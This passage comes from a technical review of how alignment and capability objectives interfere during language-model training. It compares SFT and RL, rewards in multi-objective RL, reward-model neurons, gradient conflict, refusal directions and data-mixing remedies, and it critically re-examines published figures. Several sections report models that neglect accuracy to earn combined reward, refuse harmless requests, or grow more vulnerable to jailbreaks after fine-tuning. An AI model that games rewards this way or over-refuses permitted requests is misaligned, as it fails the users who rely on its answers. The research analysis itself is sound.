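| MAXRIGHT | 84–87% | 72.4–74.2% |

All three joint methods had much higher win rates than sequential training, with little or no drop in MMLU score. The models, losses and datasets were the same, so this is good evidence that the order of training can cause interference by itself. Plain mixing did about as well as the two new methods, which suggests that the benefit comes from training on both objectives throughout and that the exact schedule matters less. The main advantage of alternating is a shorter running time, since plain mixing increased running time by as much as 58%. However, MMLU only indirectly tests what the instruction data taught, so the table may not show a decline in performance on the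 SFT objective.

### Staged SFT and staged reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues compared mixed and staged training, using both SFT and RL, on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The four tasks were mathematics, science, code and logic, and the staged runs trained on them in that order. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
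| None (starting model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 15.0 | 31.0 |
| Mixed SFT | 84.6 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Staged SFT | 78.2 | 31.1 | 14.3 | 9.0 |
| Mixed RL | 85.2 | 43.2 | 15.7 | 37.0 |
| Staged RL | 86.6 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 43.0 |

The researchers summarise this as an average relative fall of 23.1% for staged SFT and average relative gains of 7.4% for mixed SFT, 12.6% for mixed RL and 24.9% for staged RL. Tasks with low starting scores strongly affect these averages. Under staged SFT, logic fell from 31.0% to 9.0%, a relative loss of 71%, while the other three tasks lost between 5% and 11%. Without logic, the average fall would be about 7%. On average, scores fell by about 8 percentage points with staged SFT and rose by about 8 with staged RL.

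Logic was trained last, so forgetting does not easily explain its collapse. SFT on logic alone raised the logic score to 35.0%, while SFT on mathematics alone lowered it to 15.0% and SFT on science alone to 10.0%. The early stages probably damaged the model's logic so badly that the last stage could not repair it. This resembles the earlier finding that a model learned a useful task less well after safety training.

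In the single-task runs, SFT improved the trained task by 4.0 points on average but lowered the other tasks by 5.1 points, while RL improved the trained task by 6.8 points and the others by 2.3. The effect of SFT depended heavily on the task, though. SFT on code left logic unchanged and raised science by 3.5 points.

A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that staging is harmful, because the result no longer depends on a single task. When Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, staged SFT lowered all six test scores, by 11.7 points on average. Mixed SFT raised the average by 4.7 points, while specialists trained with SFT on one task each gained 3.8 points on their own tests. Mixed SFT therefore showed no overall interference compared with either the model before training or the specialists, and the conflict in the paper's title occurs mostly between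 training stages.

The comparison between SFT and RL is less controlled. The two methods used partly different training data, and the learning rate was about three times as high for SFT. The SFT examples were chains of thought from another model, whereas RL trained the model on its own responses. SFT on the model's own correct responses would have helped show whether the loss or the source of the text caused the difference in results.

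None of the four tasks is an alignment objective. A user asks for either a proof or a computer program, and the model can learn to do each well, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness often apply to the same response.

### Why reinforcement learning might interfere less

Zhu and colleagues explain their results by comparing the gradients of different tasks. They derive limits on the average size of the inner product of two tasks' gradients, which determines how a small step on task *i* affects the loss on task *j*:

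$$|I_{\text{SFT}}|\le M_i\,M_j,\qquad |I_{\text{RL}}|\le V_i\,V_j$$

$M_i$ limits the typical length of the gradient for an example response in task *i*. $V_i$ limits how much the gradients differ among the model's own responses to the same prompt. If these responses are alike, $V_i$ can be small even when $M_i$ is large.

The difference comes from how GRPO, the RL method used, handles scores. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses. Each response's multiplier is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The multipliers in a group sum to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the responses share cancels out.

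Suppose a model has two weights, and on a mathematics problem the gradients of its log-probabilities are (10, 1) for a correct response and (10, −1) for a wrong one. RL multiplies the first gradient by +1 and the second by −1, then averages them to get (0, 1). On a logic problem, the gradients are (−10, 1) for the correct response and (−10, −1) for the wrong one, and the same calculation also gives (0, 1). The inner product of the two RL updates is 1, so each task slightly helps the other. SFT on the two correct responses would use the gradients (10, 1) and (−10, 1), whose inner product is −99.

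The researchers also trained a separate model on each task and added the resulting weight changes together, doing this separately for SFT and RL. The combined SFT model kept about 65% of the single-task models' performance and did worse than the starting model, while the combined RL model kept about 94%. This fits the idea that weight changes from RL interfere less with each other.

The formulas support a weaker conclusion because they give only upper limits on interference, and SFT may not reach its high limit. Mixed SFT caused almost no interference in the same experiments. The quantity $V_i$ also limits the length of the RL gradient, so a small value slows learning as well as limiting interference.

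The paper also argues that the gradients of two tasks are nearly perpendicular, but this assumes that each task has its own prompts and independently sampled responses. That assumption fails when two objectives score the same responses. If one objective rewards exactly what the other penalises, their gradients point in opposite directions.

### Interference within reinforcement learning

Lu and Jiang studied this second situation by training models with RL on mathematics problems. Each response received separate rewards for correctness, clear steps, and brevity. They tested nine existing ways of combining objectives. The simplest gives all the rewards equal weight, and others adjust the weights or the gradients during training. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its own peak while another improved.

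Including a new method of their own, Lu and Jiang tested ten methods on three small models, for a total of 30 runs. Interference occurred in 19 of them, and accuracy was always the objective that got worse. Eighteen of the 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B, only equal weighting caused interference, and eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. When Lu and Jiang switched to GRPO, the algorithm that produced the favourable RL results above, they found interference in 21 of 30 runs.

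To check that combining the objectives had lowered accuracy, one of the Qwen2.5 models was also trained on accuracy alone. It then solved 53.5% of the problems, compared with 35.9% after training on all three rewards with equal weights. The model had solved only 2.0% before training, so comparing only against that baseline would have shown a large gain and hidden the interference. The other Qwen2.5 model, which already followed instructions, started at 48% and ended between 38% and 46% under nearly every method.

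The rewards themselves cause some of this loss. A response counts as short if it has fewer tokens than the average training response so far. As the model shortens its responses, this average falls, and eventually a correct solution is too long to count as short. When a model was trained only to be short, its responses shrank to about two tokens each and it solved no problems. But the Qwen3 model usually improved on all three objectives under the same rewards, so a trade-off built into the rewards can't explain all of the loss.

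### The covariance law

To explain how an objective can decline while the combined score rises, Lu and Jiang derive a rule for a single small training step. If $r_m$ is the reward for objective *m*, *s* is the combined score and η is the size of the step, then

$$\text{change in average } r_m\;\approx\;\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r_m,s)\big]$$

The covariance is over the model's responses to one prompt *x*, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts. It is positive if responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on objective *m*. If it is negative, training on the combined score makes objective *m* worse.

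Lu and Jiang illustrate the rule with a model that has only two possible responses. Suppose one is correct but long and disorganised, so it earns rewards of 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity and brevity. The other is wrong but short and clear, and earns 0, 1 and 1. With equal weights, their combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3. If *p* is the probability of the wrong response, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

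$$p(1-p)\,(1-0)\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac23\right)$$

which is −0.083 when *p* is 0.5. A step with η = 1 raises the probability of the wrong response to 0.58, so expected accuracy falls by 0.083, as the rule predicts. Each further step makes the wrong response more likely, until the model almost always gives it. If accuracy had more than half of the total weight, the covariance would be positive and training would favour the correct response.

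The rule worked in an experiment on following instructions but failed in one on mathematics problems. In the first, Lu and Jiang measured helpfulness by response length, up to 150 words. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score for 42% of prompts, and it ended slightly below its starting value. In the second, the covariance for accuracy was negative for fewer than 1% of training prompts, yet test accuracy fell from a peak of 50% to 36%.

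Lu and Jiang attribute the second result to the rule describing only one step. This explanation seems insufficient, because if the rule held at every step, the small gains should have added up. The rule also assumes the probabilities for each prompt can be adjusted separately, so it leaves out spillover through shared weights, and it doesn't cover prompts outside the training data. One of these omissions may account for the decline.

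A new method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever a running average of its covariance falls below a target, and never lowers the weight. With the highest target tested, final accuracy on one Qwen2.5 model rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, and the drop from peak accuracy shrank from 14.9 to 10.1 points. But the reward for brevity fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The covariance never reached this target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74% of the total. With a target low enough for the covariance to reach, COVER did no better than equal weights. On this model, much of the benefit may therefore come from weighting accuracy more heavily, which is a movement along the Pareto front.

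COVER's results were more impressive on Qwen3, where accuracy fell only 4 points from its peak, compared with 20 points with equal weights. COVER also reached the highest final accuracy of any method. In a summarisation experiment, however, it could not stop the model from shortening its summaries until they left out most of the content.

### Six losses on the same tasks

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared SFT and DPO with four other ways of fine-tuning, using the same tasks, adapters and learning rate. They fine-tuned chat models on harmless material, such as school mathematics and legal questions, and then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested

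- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss;
- SFT with a KL penalty, which discourages changes in the model's output probabilities;
- conditional training, in which a label in the prompt marks the response as safe or unsafe;
- inoculation prompting, in which half of the training prompts explicitly ask for some bad behaviour, so that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the request.

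With little training, the methods differed in how well they taught the task but hardly at all in safety. With more training on mathematics, one well-known jailbreak succeeded more often against models trained with SFT and DPO than against the others. ORPO gave the best protection but taught mathematics less well than inoculation prompting. After 800,000 tokens of training, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO model, which solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, and 9.3% of the time against the inoculation prompting model, which solved 73.5%.

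The ranking is much less clear in the averages over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training. On the legal questions, jailbreaks succeeded between 11.8% and 12.3% of the time for all six methods, with margins of error of almost 2 points. On mathematics, the KL penalty had the highest average success rate, 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for SFT and 6.8% for ORPO. This is hard to reconcile with Vennemeyer and colleagues' conclusion that KL penalties substantially reduce vulnerability.

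The training data for DPO and ORPO also contained information that the SFT data lacked, because their preference pairs included unsafe responses as the rejected examples. DPO nevertheless ended up close to SFT, and ORPO, whose objective includes the whole SFT loss, did better than either on mathematics. The SFT loss alone therefore does not explain the decline in safety, and using it does not rule out a good result.

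### A search limited to SFT

SFT may do badly in a comparison because the researchers chose poor examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reduced this risk by having AI agents search for good training methods. The agents proposed a method, trained a small model with it, looked at the scores and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

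The researchers repeated the search for one problem, sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief), with restrictions on what the agents could use. The model was a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Each score is the best method's improvement over the starting model, as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect result.

| What the agents could use | Overall score | Test of feedback on a user's work | Test of social sycophancy |
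|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with existing public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT with any data they could build | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| SFT with a KL term and any data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Letting the agents build new data did not help SFT, but adding a KL term, which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, quadrupled the score. The agents could use this term to train the model to match the copy's full set of token probabilities, or to keep the model close to the copy on other material. The first use avoids training the model to treat every alternative to a single example token as wrong. The best unrestricted method also trained the model to imitate a copy of itself, after adjusting the copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic.

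The overall score exaggerates the weakness of plain SFT because it is a geometric mean, which a single result near zero can pull down sharply. If a method closes 36% of the gap on one test and 1% on another, the geometric mean is 6%, although the ordinary average is 18.5%. SFT reduced sycophancy substantially on the feedback test. Each search also ran only once, and the scores come from the same tests on which the agents were trying to improve. The difference between 4.5% and 6.0% is too small to interpret, but the gain from the KL term is large enough to take seriously.

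SFT did much better on another problem in the same paper. In a different 2-billion-parameter model, the best method for reducing deception used the ordinary SFT loss and closed 82% of the gap. The agent built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The target response continued from the true statement and corrected the false one. These pairs play the same role as harmless lookalikes in safety training, because the model can fit both prompts only by learning to tell true statements from false ones. SFT's limitations with sycophancy do not seem to extend to alignment in general.

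Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten safety problems at once, including deception, sycophancy and help with harmful tasks. On a model with 72 billion parameters, 141 of the 227 methods they scored improved all ten. On another with 32 billion, 116 of 340 did. The most common side effect, seen in 135 of those 340 cases, was that the model became more willing to give harmful help. Since many methods improved all ten, improving one of these objectives rarely requires worsening another. Usefulness was not among the ten, though the researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests.

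### What is specific to SFT

Interference also occurs with methods other than SFT. Lu and Jiang found it in RL with every weighting scheme that successfully trained the Qwen2.5 models, and in the comparison of six losses, DPO reduced safety about as much as SFT did. SFT does not always cause interference, since mixed SFT on four reasoning tasks matched the specialists.

Training in stages seems to hurt SFT more than RL, at least for reasoning. A plausible reason is that SFT trains the model to reproduce text from other sources, even text to which it assigns low probability, while RL reinforces responses the model already generates. If so, the harm comes more from how much the examples differ from the model's own writing than from the loss, and developers can reduce that difference while still using SFT. Nobody has yet compared SFT and RL, each with mixed and staged training, on the same prompts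 and responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

SFT and RL differ in how they handle objectives that truly conflict. In the 70/30 example of label conflict, SFT produces a model that refuses 30% of the time. In Lu and Jiang's example, RL without a penalty for drifting shifts the model towards whichever response has the higher combined score and away from the other. A model that behaves inconsistently on similar prompts may therefore have been trained on conflicting SFT data, while one that consistently neglects one objective is more likely to have learned this from RL.

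## Measurements of gradients, probabilities and neurons

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of conflict, such as opposing gradients or neurons involved in both objectives. They have found many, but showing that these signs explain the drop in performance is harder, and some would look the same if the objectives were unrelated.

### What a mixed reward model keeps

In the most detailed of these studies, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's preference data. They started from six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each one separately on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, with three random seeds for each.

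To see how much of the specialists' ability the mixed model kept, they defined a measure called retention. Let *H* be the test items that the helpfulness specialist gets right, *S* the items that the harmlessness specialist gets right, and *M* the items that the mixed model gets right. Then

$$\text{retention}=\frac{|M\cap(H\cup S)|}{|H\cup S|}$$

A retention of 1 means that the mixed model gets right everything that at least one specialist got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It ranged from 0.24 on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons to 0.96 on a set of ordinary instructions.

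These averages exaggerate the interference, because the two specialists have opposite biases. On XSTest, a reward model should score a refusal higher if the prompt is harmful and an answer higher if the prompt only sounds harmful.

| Training data | Correct on harmful prompts | Correct on harmless lookalikes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
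| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

One specialist nearly always prefers the answer and the other nearly always prefers the refusal. Between them they get almost every item right, though neither can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The mixed model can distinguish them at least partly, but its retention score falls whenever it gets an item wrong that a specialist got right only because it prefers the same type of response for nearly every prompt.

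The same thing happens on the helpfulness tasks. The mixed model averaged about 50% on them and the helpfulness specialist about 51%, so by that measure training on harmlessness reduced helpfulness very little. Much of the low retention comes from items that only the harmlessness specialist got right. In the misleading comparisons with the lowest retention, that specialist scored 74%, the helpfulness specialist 23% and the mixed model 21%.

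The loss was larger on some harmful requests. On one set of dangerous prompts, the mixed model preferred the refusal 42% of the time, compared with 96% for the harmlessness specialist.

Accuracy on held-out preference data somewhat supports the prediction that interference harms larger models less. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model was about 6 points below the average of the two specialists at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The three GPT-2 models showed no such trend, although results for the largest one varied a lot between seeds.

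### Switching neurons off

In these studies, a neuron is a single unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers, and its activation is the number it produces for a given token. Tanwar and Atanasova counted a neuron as important for an objective if its average activation on that objective's data was in the top tenth. They then ablated these neurons by setting their activations to zero, and tested the model again.

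Ablating the harmlessness specialist's important neurons lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. The same ablation in the helpfulness specialist lowered accuracy by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised it by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. The researchers conclude that each specialist's important neurons support its own objective and inhibit the other.

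A simpler explanation is that ablation made the models' choices more random. After ablation, the harmlessness specialist's score on harmful XSTest prompts fell from 98.7% to 71.2%, and its score on the lookalikes rose from 5.8% to 32.8%. Both scores moved toward 50%, the score expected from choosing between the two responses at random. Scores on most of the other two-way comparisons also moved toward 50%. The researchers also found that ablation shrank the reward scores toward zero. More random choices would lower a model's score where it usually chose correctly and raise it where it usually chose incorrectly, even if no neuron inhibits anything.

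The result also depends on how researchers switch a neuron off. They can set its activation to zero or to its average. Using the average removes the neuron's information about a particular prompt but still gives later layers a typical value. In the largest mixed model, accuracy on the preference data fell from 73% to 48% when the researchers set the important neurons to zero, but only to 72% when they set them to their averages. They preferred zero because using averages gave erratic results across models. Even so, the difference suggests that much of the damage in this model came from the unusual value of zero and not from the loss of information about helpfulness or harmlessness.

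### Neurons that both objectives use

About half of the neurons that were important to either specialist were important to both. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by only 30%, so the researchers conclude that the objectives share neurons. But both specialists started from the same pretrained model, and some of its neurons are probably active on almost any text. A better comparison would be with the neurons that were most active before either specialist was trained.

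In the mixed model, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons important to only one specialist never lowered either average by more than 1.2 points. The shared group was larger, which may explain some, but probably not all, of the difference.

To find out what the shared neurons do, the researchers used patching, which means copying activations from one model into another as both process the same text. They patched the shared neurons of the mixed model twice, once with activations from each specialist. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09,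 so the two patches moved accuracy in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions.

Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons and that the competition makes the mixed model worse. The patching does show that these neurons carry some of the difference between the specialists, but it doesn't show that sharing them causes a problem. Suppose a neuron in the mixed model makes refusals score higher, and is strongly active on harmful prompts and inactive on harmless ones. That neuron serves both objectives well. In the specialist that always prefers refusals, it might be active on every prompt, and in the other specialist on none. Copying those activations into the mixed model would push it in opposite directions, even though sharing the neuron had caused no problem.

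These models were also small and only scored responses. The closest evidence from models that generate responses is in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024). Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters with SFT on general conversations, then with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data. They looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the SFT and DPO versions on the same text. This is a better criterion than average activation because it excludes neurons that are merely active on everything.

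They then patched the top 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, from the DPO model into the SFT model, repeating the patch before each new token. On a test of harmful requests, the Llama 2 model's harm score (lower is safer) fell from −2.4 to −12.0, about the same as the DPO model's −11.8. Patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect. On a harder test, patching achieved between 70% and 82% of DPO's improvement, so these neurons account for most of DPO's effect on safety.

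The researchers looked for helpfulness neurons in the same way, and many of those they found were also safety neurons. Giving the shared neurons the activations from helpfulness training made the model less safe, and giving them those from safety training made it less helpful. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why safety training makes models less helpful. The objection about neurons that respond differently to different prompts applies here too.

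They also found that the neurons for reasoning were largely separate from the safety neurons. If shared neurons were the main source of interference, safety training should do little harm to reasoning. Yet in the *Safety Tax* experiments, training on short refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points. The models and methods differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but large losses may well occur even when few neurons are shared.

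### Probability margins

Another approach is to measure whether a model has learned which response belongs to which prompt. Deng and colleagues did this in their study of forward and reversed reasoning problems. They found that mixing the two did the most damage at 7 billion parameters.

For each question, they computed

$$\Delta=\text{ALP}(y^+)-\text{ALP}(y^-)$$

where ALP is the average log-probability per token, $y^+$ is the right response and $y^-$ is the response to the reversed question. They measured this margin on 50 short problems and their 50 reversals. Training on one kind of problem kept a clear gap between the two responses, while training on both left a margin of only 0.05 to 0.1. The researchers conclude that mixing the data weakened the model's ability to tell the two kinds of reasoning apart.

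A margin of 0.05 means that each token of the right response is about 5% more probable on average, and over responses this long the difference adds up. If both have 1,000 tokens, the total difference in log-probability is 50, and the right response is more than a billion billion times as probable as the wrong one. Much of a reasoning chain is also easy to predict from the sentences before it, whatever the question was, and this pulls the average margin toward zero. The model could therefore have a small margin and still almost never start on the wrong response.

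When Deng and colleagues halved the mixture to 1,000 examples, the size of each single set, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3%. That was 2.3 points below the model trained on forward problems, compared with 11.1 points below for the full mixture. Most of the loss therefore appeared when they doubled the amount of mixed data. They interpret this as more interference from more conflicting data, but the larger mixture also involved twice as much training, at a fairly high learning rate. Training on 2,000 forward problems would show how much of the loss came from the extra training.

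The researchers also continued training with DPO, using the response to the reversed question as the rejected response. This directly teaches the model to separate the two kinds of problem. The 7-billion-parameter mixed model improved by 7.1 points, while the models of that size trained on one kind of problem got slightly worse. Poor separation may therefore have caused part of the drop in performance. After DPO, the mixed model still scored only 38.6%, below every model of its size trained on 1,000 examples.

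The results are weaker evidence about the effect of model size than the averages suggest, because one of the three tests, AIME, has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average. At 14 billion parameters, the mixed model beat the forward model by 3 points overall because it solved three more AIME problems. It did slightly worse on the other two tests combined. The clearest sign of interference is on Math 500, a larger test, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 21 points lower with the mixture than with forward training. The gap was only 1.6 points at 14 billion and 2.2 points at 3 billion. Interference may have been weaker in the largest model than in the middle one, but it was about as weak in the smallest.

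### Measuring gradient conflict

Gradients seem to measure interference more directly, because the inner product of two objectives' gradients predicts whether a small step on one will harm the other. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) tracked the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it learned to classify film reviews and to refuse harmful requests. It reports that the gradients of the two losses conflicted in a large fraction of training steps, but does not give an exact share.

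Their safety loss was also unusual because, besides ordinary SFT on refusals, it trained the model to refuse with its main safety neurons switched off and to keep its output the same whether they were on or off. The measured conflict may come partly from these extra demands, so we can't use it to estimate how often ordinary refusal examples conflict with a harmless task.

Conflict is less surprising when some of the task data are harmful. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), a quarter of the task examples were harmful, and the gradients of the task and safety losses pointed in opposing directions throughout training. The harmful examples trained the model to comply with the kind of request that the safety data trained it to refuse.

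In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied a different pair of losses, SFT and RL. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with both at the same time and computed a "gradient conflict ratio" in windows of ten steps. Over 100 steps, the ratio stayed between 0.499 and 0.513 and averaged 0.505. They describe this as a persistent conflict that makes joint training difficult.

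The paper doesn't define the ratio, but it is probably the share of weights for which the two gradients have opposite signs. It is less likely to be the share of steps with a negative inner product, because in a window of ten steps that share could only be a multiple of 0.1. Under either definition, a value near 0.5 gives no evidence of conflict, because the signs of two unrelated gradients would be equally likely to match or differ.

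Counting signs also leaves out how large the gradients are. The gradients (3, 1) and (1, −2) disagree in sign on one of two weights, as do (1, 2) and (1, −3), so both pairs have a conflict ratio of 0.5. But the first pair has an inner product of 1, so training on one objective helps the other, while the second has an inner product of −5, so training on one objective harms the other.

The same problem affects a second measurement. Yuan and colleagues trained one copy of the model with SFT and another with RL, and compared how the weights had changed. The changes had opposite signs for 44.91% of the weights, which they call severe interference. Unrelated changes would have opposite signs for about 50%, so these agreed slightly more often than chance. Among the 10% of weights that RL changed most, 48.33% had opposite signs. It may matter more that the SFT changes were about 30 times as large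 overall, because adding the two sets of changes together would mostly reproduce the SFT model.

Researchers often divide the inner product by the lengths of the gradients to get a cosine, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In a large model, the cosine is usually close to zero. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared gradients with the direction that would undo a model's safety training. The cosines were about 0.006 even where the two were significantly related. That is small, but much larger than the roughly 0.00003 typical of two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions.

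Noise makes small cosines even harder to interpret. Developers compute each gradient from a small batch of examples, and it can differ a lot from the gradient of the whole dataset. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and each batch adds unrelated noise of length 3. Two batches from the same dataset will have a cosine of about 0.1, even though they share the same true gradient. If two objectives have exactly opposite true gradients, their batches will have a cosine of about −0.1. Researchers who report the conflict between two objectives should therefore also report the cosine between two batches from the same objective, which shows how much agreement was possible.

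Even a well-measured gradient conflict may have little to do with the final result. In the 70/30 example of label conflict, the gradients oppose each other completely after the model has reached its lowest possible loss, and Lu and Jiang found interference where gradients did not strongly conflict. Measuring gradients is most useful if researchers also check whether the conflict predicts which runs or prompts will get worse.

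### More than one direction for refusal

The activations in one layer of a model form a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. To find a direction for refusal, they take the difference between the average activations on prompts the model should refuse and the average on harmless prompts. Earlier work had suggested that a single direction controls refusal. If so, it might be hard to reduce needless refusals without also weakening the necessary ones.

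In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests the model cannot carry out, and questions with missing information. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. The different kinds of refusal are therefore related but not identical.

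The researchers then steered the model by adding one of these directions to its activations. They used 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. The directions mainly changed the style of the refusal. For example, one made the model stress that it isn't human, and another made it say it was confused.

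At these strengths the model refused nearly everything, so the directions could differ little in their effect on refusals. Joad and colleagues also report that the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts rose together as they gradually increased the strength. But steering adds the same numbers to the activations on every prompt, so it can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training can, because it can change which prompts lead to a refusal. After Kim and Kim changed the wording of the safety examples, their models refused far fewer harmless requests with almost no loss of safety, so the trade-off seen in steering isn't a limit on training.

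Removing directions gave a clearer result. When the researchers removed the direction for any single kind of refusal, Gemma answered at most 14.1% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. When they removed a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds, it answered 81.1%. The mixed direction also removed most refusals in a Llama and a Qwen model, though in Qwen some of the single directions worked nearly as well. This suggests that the kinds of refusal share a large part that is hard to isolate using prompts of only one kind.

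An analysis with sparse autoencoders supports this picture. These networks break activations down into a few active features from a large set. Joad and colleagues found that many kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while other features appeared in only one or a few kinds. Spillover could occur through the shared core, since training that strengthens it for one kind of refusal could strengthen the others.

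Directions for whole objectives don't look opposed either. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) computed directions for several traits and found that those for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty tended to have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with those for sycophancy and power-seeking. The pattern was weakest in Qwen. These directions are averages over many prompts, so they could be similar even if the objectives conflict on a minority of requests.

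### Testing causes during training

Ablation and patching change a model after training. Ablation can show that the model currently depends on a neuron, and patching can show that a neuron carries enough information to change the model's behaviour. To find out whether sharing neurons made the model worse, researchers have to change the sharing during training and see whether the loss of performance changes.

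*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to this. For each of 24 pairs of tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation, the researchers fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on the other. They also identified the components that mattered most for each task. Fine-tuning usually made the model worse at the second task, and the loss tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of these components.

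That correlation could have other causes, for example that some pairs of tasks resemble each other more than others do. The researchers therefore froze the shared components and trained only the rest of the model. This recovered part of the lost performance, which is better evidence of causation than any of the ablations above. A full test would also freeze an equal number of other important components, because freezing any part of a model limits how much training can change it.

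The recovery was only partial, so changes elsewhere in the model must have caused some of the damage. The tasks were also not alignment objectives. An equivalent experiment for alignment would freeze the neurons that Chen, Wang and colleagues found to be shared, train the model on refusals, and measure how often it refuses harmless and harmful requests. If freezing reduced both kinds of refusal equally, the shared neurons would be part of how the model learns to refuse at all, and protecting them would not remove the interference.

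## Remedies that change the data

Developers can try to reduce interference by changing the training data but not the training method. They can adjust the proportions of the datasets, remove some examples, or rewrite prompts and responses. Each remedy is based on an assumption about the cause, so its results also test that assumption. For example, new proportions may help if one dataset outweighs another, but they can't resolve a label conflict. In the 70/30 example, a different ratio would only change how often the model refuses.

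### Adjusting the proportions during training

The method in *AutoMixAlign* sets the proportions automatically. A developer first trains a specialist on each dataset and records its loss on every example. The final model then trains on all the datasets together, but minimises only its excess loss, the amount by which its loss on an example *z* exceeds the specialist's:

$$\max\{\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_k,z),\;0\}$$

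Here $\theta$ is the final model's weights and $\theta_k$ is the weights of the specialist for dataset *k*. If the specialist's loss on an example is 0.3 and the model's is 0.5, the excess is 0.2. Once the model's loss falls below 0.3, the excess is zero and the example stops affecting training.

The method also shifts weight toward datasets with a larger average excess. Suppose two datasets have equal weights and average excesses of 0.4 and 0.1. With a step size of 1, the update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.4}$ and $e^{0.1}$ and rescales them to sum to one, which gives 0.57 and 0.43. One version applies these weights to the losses, and the other uses them as sampling probabilities for the datasets.

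All the tests used DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows results for a mixture of chat, coding and harmlessness data. IFEval measures instruction-following, MBPP measures programming, and ToxiGen measures whether the model avoids toxic text.

| Training | IFEval | MBPP | ToxiGen | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.3% | 49.9% | 51.6% | 39.2% |
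| Best specialist on each test | 43.4% | 52.2% | 100.0% | – |
| Plain mixture | 38.6% | 50.0% | 99.9% | 51.0% |
| Equal sampling from each dataset | 47.5% | 27.7% | 100.0% | 45.0% |
| Adaptive loss weights | 48.4% | 54.3% | 95.9% | 54.4% |
| Adaptive sampling | 43.6% | 55.8% | 99.8% | 53.2% |

Both adaptive models beat the best specialists on IFEval and MBPP, so the datasets did not make a trade-off between chat and coding necessary. Label conflict cannot explain why the other mixtures did worse, because the preference labels were the same in every mixture. The interference must have occurred because training on one dataset changed weights that were important for the others.

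It is less clear that changing the proportions during training helped. With only chat and coding data, the adaptive sampling probabilities ended up close to equal, but that model scored 51.1% on MBPP, compared with 36.3% for a model trained with equal sampling throughout. The probabilities did differ early in training, but the adaptive method also stops training on examples the model has already learned as well as the specialist, which may have prevented much of the damage. On a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, equal sampling averaged 53.2% and the adaptive versions 53.5% and 53.8%, so a fixed change in the proportions achieved almost all of the benefit.

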